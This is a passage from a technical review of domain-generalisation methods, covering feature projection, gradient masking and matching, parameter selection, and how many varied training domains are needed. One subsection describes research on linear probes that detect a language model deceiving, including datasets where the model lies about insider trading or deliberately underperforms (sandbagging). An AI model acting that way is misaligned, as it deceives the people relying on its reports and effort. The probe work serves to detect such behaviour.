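| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

A network using the first 16 components could fit more than 99% of its training images, but most of what it learned did not generalise to new images from the same source. Keeping only enough components to explain 72% of the variance would have discarded most of the useful signal.

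These are components of the input, and a trained network may amplify a faint pattern into a strong direction in its features. The test images also come from the same source as the training images, so the experiment shows that weak components are predictive, not that they are stable. Prach and Lampert point out that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can wipe out a signal this faint, so classifiers built to withstand such changes cannot use it. That is a reason to distrust weak components, but the changes that come with a new camera or hospital aren't chosen to fool the classifier, and whether they disturb weak components more than strong ones has to be tested separately.

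### Choosing components for a deception probe

The most direct test of variance as a guide to transfer comes from language models. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from honest responses using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier work on truth directions had found that this layer transferred best. The training data were role-playing scenarios with an opportunity to lie. There were three target datasets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and reports on a trade it made using inside information. In the second, it is asked to confirm that it used no inside information. In the third, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging).

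They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that used all the activations scored 0.874 on the confirmation dataset, which left little room for improvement, but only 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, scored 0.936 on the reports and 0.869 on sandbagging, so those components contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe used the wrong directions.

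Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better subset of those 100 components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on the target, fitting the probe's weights to the role-playing data each time. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. Keeping the same number of top-variance components worked equally well on the confirmation dataset but much worse on the two harder ones.

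| Probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search uses labelled examples from the target, so it is not a domain generalisation method. It shows that a transferable subspace exists and gives a ceiling for methods that must find one without those labels. The ceiling is rough because a simple search may not find the best subset.

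The published lists number components from the highest variance to the lowest. The components that the search chose have a median rank of 62 for the trading reports, 71 for the confirmation dataset and 46 for sandbagging. Picking at random from the first 100 would give a median of about 50, so variance seems to have had almost no bearing on the choice. None of the five highest-variance components appears in any of the three lists. By contrast, the 15 components that the role-playing probe relied on most have a median rank of 8 and include all of the first eight. A probe restricted to those 15 transferred no better than one that used every component.

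Choosing the components that best separate the classes in the target data was also unreliable. A probe trained on role-playing and restricted to these components did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can be informative in both datasets and still mislead if its relation to deception differs between them, which is how the first section defines a spurious direction.

To choose components without target data, Yoo and Skapars gave another language model, GPT-5-mini, the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No rating exceeded 6. On the trading reports, the 19 components that received a 6 in two separate runs closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search; on sandbagging, they closed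 25%. The 19 components with the highest variance did much worse on both.

The judge gave a 6 to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with providing details, and a 3 to one that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status. The search had selected the second component for both of the harder targets, even though it seems an obvious candidate for removal. The judge's choices are therefore informed guesses about meaning, and they were not enough to make the sandbagging probe reliable. The study also covers only one model and one training dataset. However, the judge could consider what each direction is about, which variance does not measure.

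## Can parameters or gradients be restricted instead of features?

The methods so far choose directions in a network's features. Another family controls which parameters (the network's weights) may change during training, and how. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, illustrate the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows that show the answers, and the other has handwritten solutions. A reader could solve the puzzles in both by following the arrows in one and the notes in the other, but only learning to play chess would help with a third book.

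Training computes a gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing a separate gradient g_e for each domain e shows whether an update would help in every domain or only some. ERM discards this information by averaging the gradients. The hypothesis is that an update that helps in every domain encodes a mechanism the domains share, while one that helps in a single domain encodes that domain's peculiarities.

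### Projecting gradients and projecting features

For a linear head with score w·z, the gradient is E[rz], where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. Applying the projector P from the first section gives

P E[rz] = E[r Pz].

If w starts at zero, projected updates never give it a component along a removed direction, so w·z = w·(Pz) throughout training. This makes r the same as in training on projected features, so gradient descent takes the same steps in both cases.

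Projecting the gradient is equivalent to projecting the features only if w starts with no component along the removed directions. Projecting the gradient leaves any such component unchanged, so it can still affect the output, whereas projecting the features removes its effect. The equivalence also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its update can have a component along a removed direction even when the projected gradient has none.

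In a deeper layer with weight matrix W and input h, the gradient is E[δhᵀ], where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying by P on the right gives E[δ(Ph)ᵀ], so the updates don't change how W acts on the chosen directions of h. But the layer's initial weights still pass those directions on to the next layer. Setting the initial weights to zero, as for the head, would erase what the layer learned in pretraining.

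Later layers can then amplify the shortcut. Suppose a small network for the two-feature example computes h = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ and then the score vh, with c₂ frozen at 0.5. Training can still reach v = 12/19 and c₁ = 5/12, which gives weights of 5/19 on z₁ and 6/19 on z₂. These are the ERM weights, so freezing c₂, the only parameter applied directly to the spurious feature, has no effect on the final predictor.

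In a real network, one early weight can also help detect several features, such as an animal's outline and blades of grass. And the features change as the earlier layers train, so a direction that represents the background at the start may represent something else later.

### Masking gradients that disagree

Parascandolo and colleagues' method, the AND-mask, checks the sign of each parameter's gradient in each of d domains. It multiplies the average gradient for parameter j by

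m_j = 1 if |Σ_e sign(g_e,j)| ≥ τd, and 0 otherwise.

With τ = 1, a parameter changes only if its gradient has the same sign in every domain, while τ = 0 gives ordinary training.

The AND-mask was tested on synthetic data in which two interlocking spirals determine the label in every domain. Each domain also has its own simple shortcut, and a linear boundary can combine these shortcuts to classify all the training data perfectly. In the test data the shortcuts are random. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, while invariant risk minimisation and several standard regularisers failed. It worked most reliably with a penalty on the size of the weights, which helped to suppress neurons that responded to the shortcuts at the start of training. By the analysis above, the mask alone would have left those neurons in place.

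The mask can also work without domain labels. Parascandolo and colleagues treated every CIFAR-10 image as its own domain and shuffled all the labels, which left no shared mechanism to learn. Ordinary training memorised the labels, but masking with a slightly raised threshold prevented this. With the correct labels, the masked network still learned normally. When they shuffled only a quarter of the labels, it mostly predicted the true class of the mislabelled images.

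The two-feature example shows that the mask can keep a spurious feature. With squared loss, the best weights on (z₁, z₂) are (1/3, 1/3) in the first training domain and (1/6, 1/3) in the second, so the best weight is the same in both domains for the spurious feature z₂ but differs for the stable feature z₁. Masked gradient descent that starts from zero, with small steps and τ = 1, increases both weights until the gradients for z₁ conflict, and then increases only the weight on z₂. It stops near (0.21, 0.32), which gives 39% accuracy in the new domain, compared with 45% for ERM. With logistic loss, the optimal weights are (2, 2) and (2, 4), so the weight on z₂ differs instead, but using z₂ still reduces the loss in both domains.

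The result would be different if the spurious correlation reversed between the training domains. With a = 2 in one domain and a = −1 in the other, the gradients for the weight on z₂ have opposite signs from the start, so the mask holds that weight at zero and the classifier is 84% accurate in every domain.

The strictness that blocks random patterns can also block learning. If the gradients' signs were independent coin flips, all of them would match 25% of the time with three domains and 0.003% of the time with 16. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, describe the resulting "dead zones", where a parameter receives no gradient. A tiny, noisy gradient in one domain can block an update that is large and consistent in the others. In their tests on the spirals, the AND-mask depended heavily on momentum, the optimiser's running average of past gradients, which can carry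 a parameter out of a dead zone. It was also sensitive to noise and the initial weights.

The SAND-mask replaces the AND-mask's on-off mask with a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the sizes of the gradients diverge. This change lost most of the AND-mask's advantage on the spirals, where the AND-mask scored 88.0%, the SAND-mask 49.2% and ERM 45.8%. Neither mask beat ERM on average across seven standard image benchmarks, where the AND-mask scored 65.5%, the SAND-mask 64.6% and ERM 66.6%. The spirals have 16 training domains with different shortcuts, which unusually favours a method that counts gradient signs.

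### Matching gradients

Other methods add a term to the loss instead of blocking updates. Fish (2021) rewards large inner products gᵢ·gⱼ between domains' gradients. Fishr (2022) penalises differences between domains in the variance of per-example gradients.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, brought these methods into one theory. Their own version minimises

(1/K) Σᵢ [Lᵢ + α‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² + β‖Hᵢ − H̄‖²],

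where Lᵢ is the loss in domain i, K is the number of domains, and ḡ and H̄ are averages. The Hessian Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Fish corresponds to the gradient term and Fishr approximately to the Hessian term. Invariant risk minimisation penalises the size of each domain's gradient, which also brings the gradients together.

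Chen and colleagues prove that smaller differences between the training domains' gradients and Hessians tighten a bound on the loss in a new domain. If one classifier is optimal in every training domain, its gradients are all zero and the main remaining term is the difference between Hessians. The proof requires the new domain to be a mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues argue that this generally holds, because a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. That seems too optimistic, because a developer has only a few fixed domains and cannot choose them the way one chooses Gaussians. In the two-feature example, no mixture of the domains with a = 1 and a = 2 gives the domain with a = −1.

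The theory also links gradients to features. For a linear head with squared loss, the gradient is E[zzᵀ]w − E[zy] and the Hessian is E[zzᵀ], up to a constant factor. The Hessian is therefore the features' second-moment matrix, so matching Hessians across domains is much like matching feature covariances.

In the two-feature example, the difference between the two domains' gradients is (w₂, w₁ + 3w₂ − 1). This is zero only at w = (1, 0), so a strong gradient-matching penalty selects the stable feature, which the AND-mask failed to do. But matching moments has the weakness described in the second section. If, as in that section, the stable feature's strength and noise variance both rise from 1 to 1.5 in the second training domain, its relation to the label is unchanged, but its second moment E[z₁²] rises from 2 to 1.5² + 1.5 = 3.75. The difference between the gradients becomes (1.75w₁ + 2w₂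 − 0.5, 2w₁ + 3w₂ − 1), which is zero only at (−0.4, 0.6). With these weights, in the new domain, where a = −1 and z₁ has its original strength and noise, the score of a positive example has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.72, so accuracy is 8%.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on the final layer, using features that ISR-Mean had already projected. It gave modest further gains in worst-group accuracy over ERM, from 84.6% to 86.2% on Waterbirds, from 72.2% to 74.2% on CelebA and from 68.8% to 69.7% on MultiNLI.

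Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* that Fish may not achieve the gradient agreement it aims for. To avoid computing second derivatives, a common version of Fish trains a copy of the network on one domain after another, then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. Do and colleagues tracked the angles between Fish's updates and each domain's gradient on coloured digits and PACS. The angles fluctuated considerably, and those for different domains correlated less than under ERM. They attribute this to training on the domains in sequence.

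The objection applies more to Fish than to gradient matching in general. It also relies on an indirect measure, since two angles can rise and fall together while both remain large. In the same paper's benchmark table, Fish still averages 69.1%, slightly above ERM's 68.7%.

Do and colleagues start from ERM's average update and add a correction of limited size, built from a weighted combination of the domains' updates. Their method reached 71.7% in the same table, but with hyperparameters chosen using data from the test domain. With validation data from the training domains only, the settings they report average between 64.6% and 66.9%. Shahtalebi and colleagues list 66.6% for ERM under that rule, so the advantage largely disappears.

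### Searching for points where gradients agree

Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, leave the loss function unchanged and look for better weights from which to minimise it. After a short warm-up, their algorithm pauses at each of 100 training steps and tries 250 small random changes to the weights. It accepts a change if the gradients of the least similar pair of domains become more aligned and the loss does not rise by 0.1 or more. Ordinary training then continues.

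On the VLCS photographs, the gradients remained more aligned after the search ended, while under ERM their similarity stayed low. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 66.3%. Adding the search to other methods usually raised accuracy by about one point, but it lowered the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation by 2.1 points on the four benchmarks tested. The search also requires a lot of computation: 25,000 extra gradient calculations per domain, compared with 5,000 ordinary training steps on most of the benchmarks.

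### Choosing which parameters to train

Earlier pruning methods switched off some of the network's features during training. RSC (2020) mutes the features with the largest gradients so that the network has to use others. DomainDrop (2023) masks the channels that are most sensitive to the domain. RSC is based on the assumption that the strongest features are suspect. DomainDrop relies on differences between domains instead, so it can mask a feature that is domain-specific but not spurious.

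Newer work starts from a large pretrained network and selects a few parameters to train. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, argue that many pretrained weights may already suit the unseen domain, so that changing all of them does harm. Their method, JPS, considers only the first linear layer of the feed-forward part of selected transformer blocks, and applies two criteria:

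1. *Significance in every domain.* For each domain i, compute the gradient gᵢ,ⱼ of every candidate parameter j on a sample of that domain's training data. Keep the fraction ρ with the largest absolute values, then retain only the parameters that pass in all domains.
2. *Aligned direction.* For each remaining parameter, compute Σᵢ(gᵢ,ⱼ − ḡⱼ)², where ḡⱼ is its average gradient across domains. Keep the parameter if this is no greater than the average over the remaining parameters.

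JPS chooses the parameters once, before training, and then trains them with the ordinary classification loss.

The second criterion doesn't strictly test direction. Suppose two parameters pass the first test, one with gradients (1, −1) and the other with (5, 8). Their variances are 2 and 4.5, with an average of 3.25, so JPS would keep the parameter whose gradients oppose each other and reject the one whose gradients agree. Dividing by the size of the gradients would avoid this. The paper also reverses the inequality in the proposition behind this step, but the algorithm still removes the parameters with high variance.

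Pan and colleagues justify the selection with a bound on the loss in a new domain. It contains the term

(1/N) Σᵢ β²/[(Cᵢ + 2(1 − ρ))n],

where N is the number of training domains, n is the number of examples, β is a constant and Cᵢ is the smallest absolute gradient among the selected parameters in domain i. Selecting fewer parameters with larger gradients makes the term smaller. But reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.0001 changes 2(1 − ρ) only from 1.8 to 2.0, so the direct effect of sparsity in the bound is slight.

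The measured gains are larger. The table gives accuracy on the domain left out of training, with JPS applied to the last eight blocks of the CLIP transformer.

| Network and method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer, ERM | 93.7% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| CLIP transformer, JPS | 96.0% | 83.7% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 76.4% |
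| ResNet-50, ERM | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-50, JPS | 89.6% | 82.1% | 70.3% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 67.4% |

On OfficeHome, JPS trained only about 500 of the transformer's 86 million parameters, apart from the final classifier.

Agreement between domains explains only part of this. Pan and colleagues also tried choosing parameters by their summed gradients, without checking each domain separately. This version also improved as they trained fewer parameters, so an important part of the benefit seems to come from leaving most of the pretrained network unchanged. Requiring significance in every domain helped further, and the variance criterion added a little more. However, freezing parameters also preserves any shortcuts from pretraining, such as CLIP's reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

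### Scoring parameters by their sensitivity

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, released in January, train all the parameters but penalise some more than others. They score parameter θₖ in domain d by its Jacobian energy, which is the average squared change in the network's output f per unit change in the parameter:

sₖ⁽ᵈ⁾ = Var(θₖ) E_d[‖∂f/∂θₖ‖²].

They set Var(θₖ) to 1 for simplicity. The coefficient cₖ is the standard deviation of these scores across domains, divided by their mean. Training then minimises

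L + λ Σₖ cₖ(∂L/∂θₖ)²,

and recomputes the coefficients every two epochs (passes through the data). In practice, Han and colleagues estimate the scores from squared gradients of the loss, which also depend on the labels.

For a linear head, ∂f/∂wₖ is the feature zₖ, so the Jacobian energy is E[zₖ²]. In the two-feature example, z₁ has energy 2 in both training domains, while z₂ has energies 2 and 5. Their coefficients of variation are 0 and 0.43, which correctly identifies z₂ as the spurious feature. If a instead went from 1 to −1, both coefficients would be 0 and the score would not reflect the reversal. If the stable feature's strength and noise variance both rose to 1.5 in the second domain, its energies would be 2 and 3.75, giving a coefficient of 0.30 although its relation to the label had not changed. Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a nonzero coefficient indicates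 domain-specific variation, but such variation does not make the parameter spurious.

It is also unclear how the penalty would stop a network from using a shortcut. The penalty depends on the slope of the loss, and at a minimum of the pooled loss every slope is zero. The ERM weights in the two-feature example therefore also minimise the penalised loss, whatever the coefficients. Mini-batch gradients are noisy and rarely exactly zero, so the penalty can still affect training, but near a minimum it mainly penalises this noise.

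The method nevertheless improved accuracy on all five benchmarks with a ResNet-50:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| DSP-Reg | 87.5% | 80.1% | 69.4% | 50.7% | 45.6% | 66.7% |

On PACS, setting every coefficient to 1 reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 85.8%, and computing the coefficients only once gave 85.7%. So the weighting seems to matter, even if the theory does not explain why. Han and colleagues describe the average as state of the art, but their comparison omits SWAD, which averages 66.9% in the results that Pan and colleagues list.

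### When every domain shares the shortcut

Ballas and Diou present equal gradients as a necessary condition for a domain-invariant representation. The condition is not sufficient, because gradients also align for a shortcut that works in every training domain. With squared loss and both weights at zero, the gradients in the two-feature example are proportional to (−1, −1) and (−1, −2). They point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and a gradient descent step with either one increases the weight on the spurious feature.

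If a were 1.5 in both training domains, the two domains would have identical gradients, Hessians and Jacobian energies at every setting of the weights, so no method in this section could detect that z₂ was less reliable than z₁. Parascandolo and colleagues' chess books avoid this problem only because their shortcuts differ from book to book.

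## How many domains are needed, and how different must they be?

Comparing domains can expose a spurious feature only if the feature behaves differently in at least two of them. When there are many spurious features, one pair of domains may expose some and miss others, so both the number of domains and the differences between them matter.

### One more domain than there are spurious dimensions

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that invariant risk minimisation needs at least d_s + 1 domains in the linear Gaussian model from the second section, where d_s is the number of spurious features and each domain has unlimited data. The method accepts a representation if the same linear classifier on top of it is optimal in every domain. With more than d_s domains, every useful representation that meets this condition ignores the spurious features, barring coincidences. With E ≤ d_s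 domains whose spurious means are linearly independent, some representation meets the condition while using d_s + 1 − E spurious directions. This representation also gives a lower training loss than the best classifier restricted to invariant features, so minimising the training loss favours it.

In domain e, let the d_s spurious features z_e have mean yμ_e and noise variance σ_e². For a unit vector p, the best weight on the combination p·z_e is 2p·μ_e/σ_e². The combination looks invariant if this weight is the same in every domain, which means that p is perpendicular to all the differences between the vectors μ_e/σ_e². With E domains, at most E − 1 of these differences are linearly independent, so they impose at most E − 1 conditions on p. This leaves at least d_s − (E − 1) dimensions of spurious combinations that look invariant.

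The two-feature example shows this if we add a second spurious feature z₃, also with noise variance 1. For positive examples, the means of (z₂, z₃) are (1, 2) in the first training domain and (2, 1) in the second. Both means change between the domains, but z₂ + z₃ has mean 3 in each. The score z₁ + 1.5(z₂ + z₃) satisfies the invariant risk minimisation constraint. It is 99% accurate in both training domains but 20% accurate in a new domain where the means are (−1, −1). The sum z₂ + z₃ alone also satisfies the constraint, and is 98% accurate in training, compared with 84% for the stable feature z₁.

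A third training domain with means (2, 2) would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 4 rather than 3. A domain with means (1.5, 1.5) would not show this, because that point lies on the line between the first two. Similarly, a new hospital that resembles an average of the existing ones adds data but doesn't help rule out any more directions.

The number of domains needed depends on the method as well as the problem. ISR-Cov needs only two domains if their noise levels differ, and the round-by-round matching algorithm of Chen and colleagues (2021) needs a number that grows logarithmically with d_s. Chen and colleagues also proved that ERM and invariant risk minimisation don't benefit from the varying covariances that their algorithm uses. With d_s domains or fewer, ERM can still do no better than chance when the spurious means reverse, and invariant risk minimisation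 can still accept a purely spurious feature. In their simulations with 3 invariant features, 32 spurious features and 3 to 15 training domains, the matching algorithm had the highest test accuracy for the same number of domains.

No fixed number of training domains guarantees success when the representation can be nonlinear, as in a deep network. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a representation that outputs only the invariant features near the training domains' spurious means, and includes the spurious features everywhere else. It passes the invariance test almost perfectly, because hardly any training examples lie elsewhere. In a new domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like ERM, and its error can exceed 97% if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough. Ruling this out would require training domains that cover the whole space of spurious features,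 in which case ERM should do well too. The construction is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

### Domains that do not differ

As the previous section noted, comparing gradients exposes nothing in the original two-feature example if a = 1.5 in both training domains. The same is true of any other statistic, because the two domains have the same distribution. The data are equally compatible with a world in which z₁ is the feature that later changes:

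| Classifier | Training domains | New domain where z₂ reverses (a = −1) | New domain where z₁ reverses instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ only | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| z₂ only | 93% | 16% | 93% |
| ERM, z₁ + 1.5z₂ | 96% | 39% | 76% |

We could not work out which column to expect from these two domains alone, however much data we had. We would need prior knowledge, such as knowing that one feature is an animal's shape and the other is its background.

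Very large datasets don't remove the need for variety. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on subsets of LAION, a web-scale image collection. Each subset contained either only natural images or only renditions such as drawings. CLIP then generalised between domains only about as well as models trained on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset. Its usual robustness to changes of style therefore seems to come largely from training on many styles.

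### Measuring environment diversity

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much domains must differ. They divide a d-dimensional feature space into a k-dimensional invariant subspace and a perpendicular spurious subspace of d − k dimensions. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every domain. The main statistical results also require these features to have the same distribution in every domain, which excludes a feature whose relation to the label is stable but whose strength varies between domains.

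Their measure of diversity, γ, has three steps:

1. Fix a value of the invariant features. For each spurious feature, compute its average in each domain among examples with that value, and take the range of these averages across domains.
2. Take the largest range over the spurious features and square it.
3. Average the result over all values of the invariant features, and take the square root.

In the two-feature example, the average of z₂ given z₁ is a·tanh(z₁), so γ is about 0.74 times the difference in a between domains. It is 0.74 when a goes from 1 to 2, 1.48 when a goes from 1 to −1, and 0 when a is 1.5 in both domains. So γ can be used to detect the reversal from 1 to −1, which comparing p(z₂) cannot do. But calculating γ requires knowing which features are invariant, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

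Because γ depends on the most variable spurious feature, it can be large even if some spurious directions never change. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use a matrix of domain differences,

F = Σ_{e<e′} (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

for a model in which the spurious features equal μ_e times the label plus noise. An eigenvector of F with eigenvalue zero is a spurious direction that no pair of domains exposes. The example with z₂ and z₃ shows the difference between the two measures:

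| Spurious means in the training domains | Eigenvalues of F | Is z₂ + z₃ exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 1) | 2 and 0 | no |
| (1, 2), (2, 1), (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 0 | no |
| (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | yes |

Identifying the invariant subspace depends on the smallest eigenvalue, for the same reason that GRIT needs matched pairs that vary every nuisance. If this eigenvalue is above zero then, barring coincidences, the invariant subspace is the only k-dimensional subspace whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. F has rank at most E − 1, so a positive smallest eigenvalue requires at least d − k + 1 domains, which is again d_s + 1. If all the μ_e are equal, F is zero and every k-dimensional subspace satisfies the invariance condition, so the right one cannot be identified even with unlimited data.

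### How many examples are needed

Smaller differences between domains take more examples to detect. Suppose a developer estimates the strength a of the spurious feature from n examples in each of two domains. The estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/n), so the true difference equals three standard errors when n is 18 divided by the square of the difference. That is 18 examples per domain if the strengths differ by 1, and 1,800 if they differ by 0.1.

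Zhou and colleagues find the same inverse-square relationship for recovering a whole subspace. The critical number of examples per domain is

n* = C·k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where C depends on the noise and on how well conditioned the data are. The factor k(d − k) is the number of parameters that specify a k-dimensional subspace. For a line in a plane it is 1, the line's angle. With fewer than n*/2 examples per domain, every estimator has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than 2n*, some estimator has an expected squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nEγ²).

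Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. Doubling the number of domains halves the data required per domain but leaves the total unchanged, so in this formula extra domains help no more than extra examples. Domains matter separately because the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to be at least a fixed multiple of γ², which again takes d_s + 1 domains that differ in every spurious direction. The theorem also assumes that the invariance test becomes steadily harder to pass as a subspace moves away from the true one, and it doesn't establish which problems satisfy this assumption.

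### When the search may take too long

Even with enough data, a practical algorithm may be unable to find the subspace. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction. Each example consists of a long vector Z and one extra number W. The label Y depends on Z only through v·Z, where v is an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. The shortcut is W = μ_e·Y + noise, and two domains with different μ_e are enough.

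An exhaustive search can score each direction in a fine grid by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty if its covariance with the label differs between domains. The direction v scores highest, and the number of examples needed to find it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially. Zhou and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time algorithm that closely approximates v would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is hard.

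The planted clique problem motivates this assumption. The task is to find a hidden group of vertices in a random graph of m vertices, where every pair within the group is connected and every other pair is connected with probability ½. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find the group when it is much smaller than √m. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Zhou and colleagues cite supporting work from 1992 to 2013.

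A fast algorithm for planted clique would undermine this motivation without refuting the theorem, because the theorem rests on a separate assumption. Known reductions from planted clique lead to problems about the correlation between two vectors, whereas a label is a single number. Zhou and colleagues show that the single-number version can be easy. For instance, if the covariance of Z with Y points along v, averaging Y·Z over the examples reveals v. They therefore assume that a hard version exists rather than deriving it from an established result.

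The difficulty in their construction also comes mainly from finding v within Z, which has the same distribution in every domain. This would be just as hard with one domain and no shortcut. The shortcut W is easy to detect and delete because it is a separate coordinate whose covariance with the label differs visibly between domains. If the assumption holds, the theorem shows that finding the best invariant direction can be infeasible, but it does not show that removing a shortcut can be infeasible.

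Zhou and colleagues also list structures that make the problem easier:

- the invariant subspace involves few features;
- a matrix of differences between domains has a clear gap between its invariant and spurious eigenvalues;
- spurious features have correlations with the label that vary detectably while those of invariant features stay constant;
- the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated within each domain.

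Covariance subtraction relies on this kind of gap. When features can be tested individually by their correlations, the number of examples needed per domain grows only logarithmically with the number of features and domains.

### Experiments on diversity and sample size

The synthetic experiments normally used four domains and 20 features, 4 of them invariant. Some spurious features partly imitated invariant ones. Exhaustive search was feasible because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20. It needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best polynomial-time method to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues say that these problems do not implement their hard construction, so the gap shows that the practical methods they tried were inefficient here but does not rule out better ones.

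They then varied one factor at a time and measured the percentage of invariant features that were correctly selected:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

Choosing 4 of the 20 features at random would find 20% of the invariant ones on average, so low diversity left the method with no useful information. The main theorem does not cover these experiments, because four domains give F a rank of at most 3 and there are 16 spurious dimensions. The methods could still succeed because they only had to choose among individual features, not arbitrary directions.

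On a version of ColoredMNIST with 2,000 training images, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for invariant risk minimisation. Diversity helped both methods almost equally. One explanation is that when colour is less reliable in some training images, even a model trained on the pooled data relies on it less. At γ = 0 the domains are identical, so the 7-point advantage of invariant risk minimisation there must come from something other than comparing domains.

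The results on CelebA and Waterbirds are weaker evidence because the "high diversity" condition removes the shortcut from the training data instead of making it vary. The training domains shared a spurious bias of 0.9 in the "low diversity" condition and 0 in the "high diversity" condition. Worst-group accuracy for ERM rose from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds and from 76% to 89% on CelebA, but one would expect removing the shortcut to raise accuracy even if diversity had no effect.

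Sample size also mattered. With γ = 0.4 and 500 coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 72% out of domain, 10 points below a network trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 digits, the gap was 2 points. Kamath and colleagues (2021) had similarly found, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, that the method is "extremely fragile to sampling" and can generalise worse than ERM.

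### A diagnostic for diversity

γ cannot be observed, so Zhou and colleagues propose estimating it from a network trained by ERM. For each feature, they compute the correlation with the label in each domain and take the range across domains. The estimate is the median of these ranges over all features. If it is small, they recommend collecting more varied domains before collecting more examples or trying other algorithms. If it is large but the sample is small relative to n*, they recommend collecting more examples.

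The estimate was higher in the better-performing condition on all three datasets. On ColoredMNIST, it rose from 0.12 to 0.45 as the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimisation rose from 61% to 84%. There are only six data points, two per dataset, and in two of the datasets the conditions differed in shortcut strength.

The median is also a risky choice. If only 10 of 100 features are spurious, the median range can be zero however much those 10 vary, so a strong shortcut confined to a few features would look like a lack of diversity. The whole distribution of ranges would be more informative. A low median can even be a good sign. During training with invariant risk minimisation, the estimate fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, presumably because the network was suppressing colour. The diagnostic therefore has to use ERM features. There is no threshold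 for "small", and the constant C in n* is unknown, so the procedure can compare possible datasets but can't certify one as sufficient.

### Why more domains leave less in common

Adding domains also has a drawback for methods that require features to behave identically in all of them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* that the information these features carry about the label can only stay the same or shrink as domains are added.

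The argument is simple. Suppose a representation must have the same p(z|y) in every domain on a list. A longer list adds requirements and removes none, so every representation that passes the longer test also passes the shorter one. The best of a smaller set of candidates cannot beat the best of a larger set that contains it. The formal version maximises

I(Z; Y) − λ Σ_{i<j} I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j}).

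The first term is the information that the features Z carry about the label. Each term in the sum is a penalty that measures how well the features reveal which of two domains an example came from, once its class is known. Adding domains adds more of these penalties, none of which can be negative.

The comparison has to use the same label proportions throughout. If a new domain turns a pool with 90% positives into a balanced one, the label's entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so an unchanged feature can carry more information about the label.

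The theorem is about information in training, not accuracy in a new domain. With the two training domains at a = 1.5, both features pass the test, and the ERM classifier is 96% accurate in training but 39% accurate in the new domain with a = −1. Adding a third training domain with a = 1 makes z₂ fail the test. The remaining feature, z₁, carries less information and is only 84% accurate in training, but it is also 84% accurate in the new domain, so the developer wants z₂ removed.

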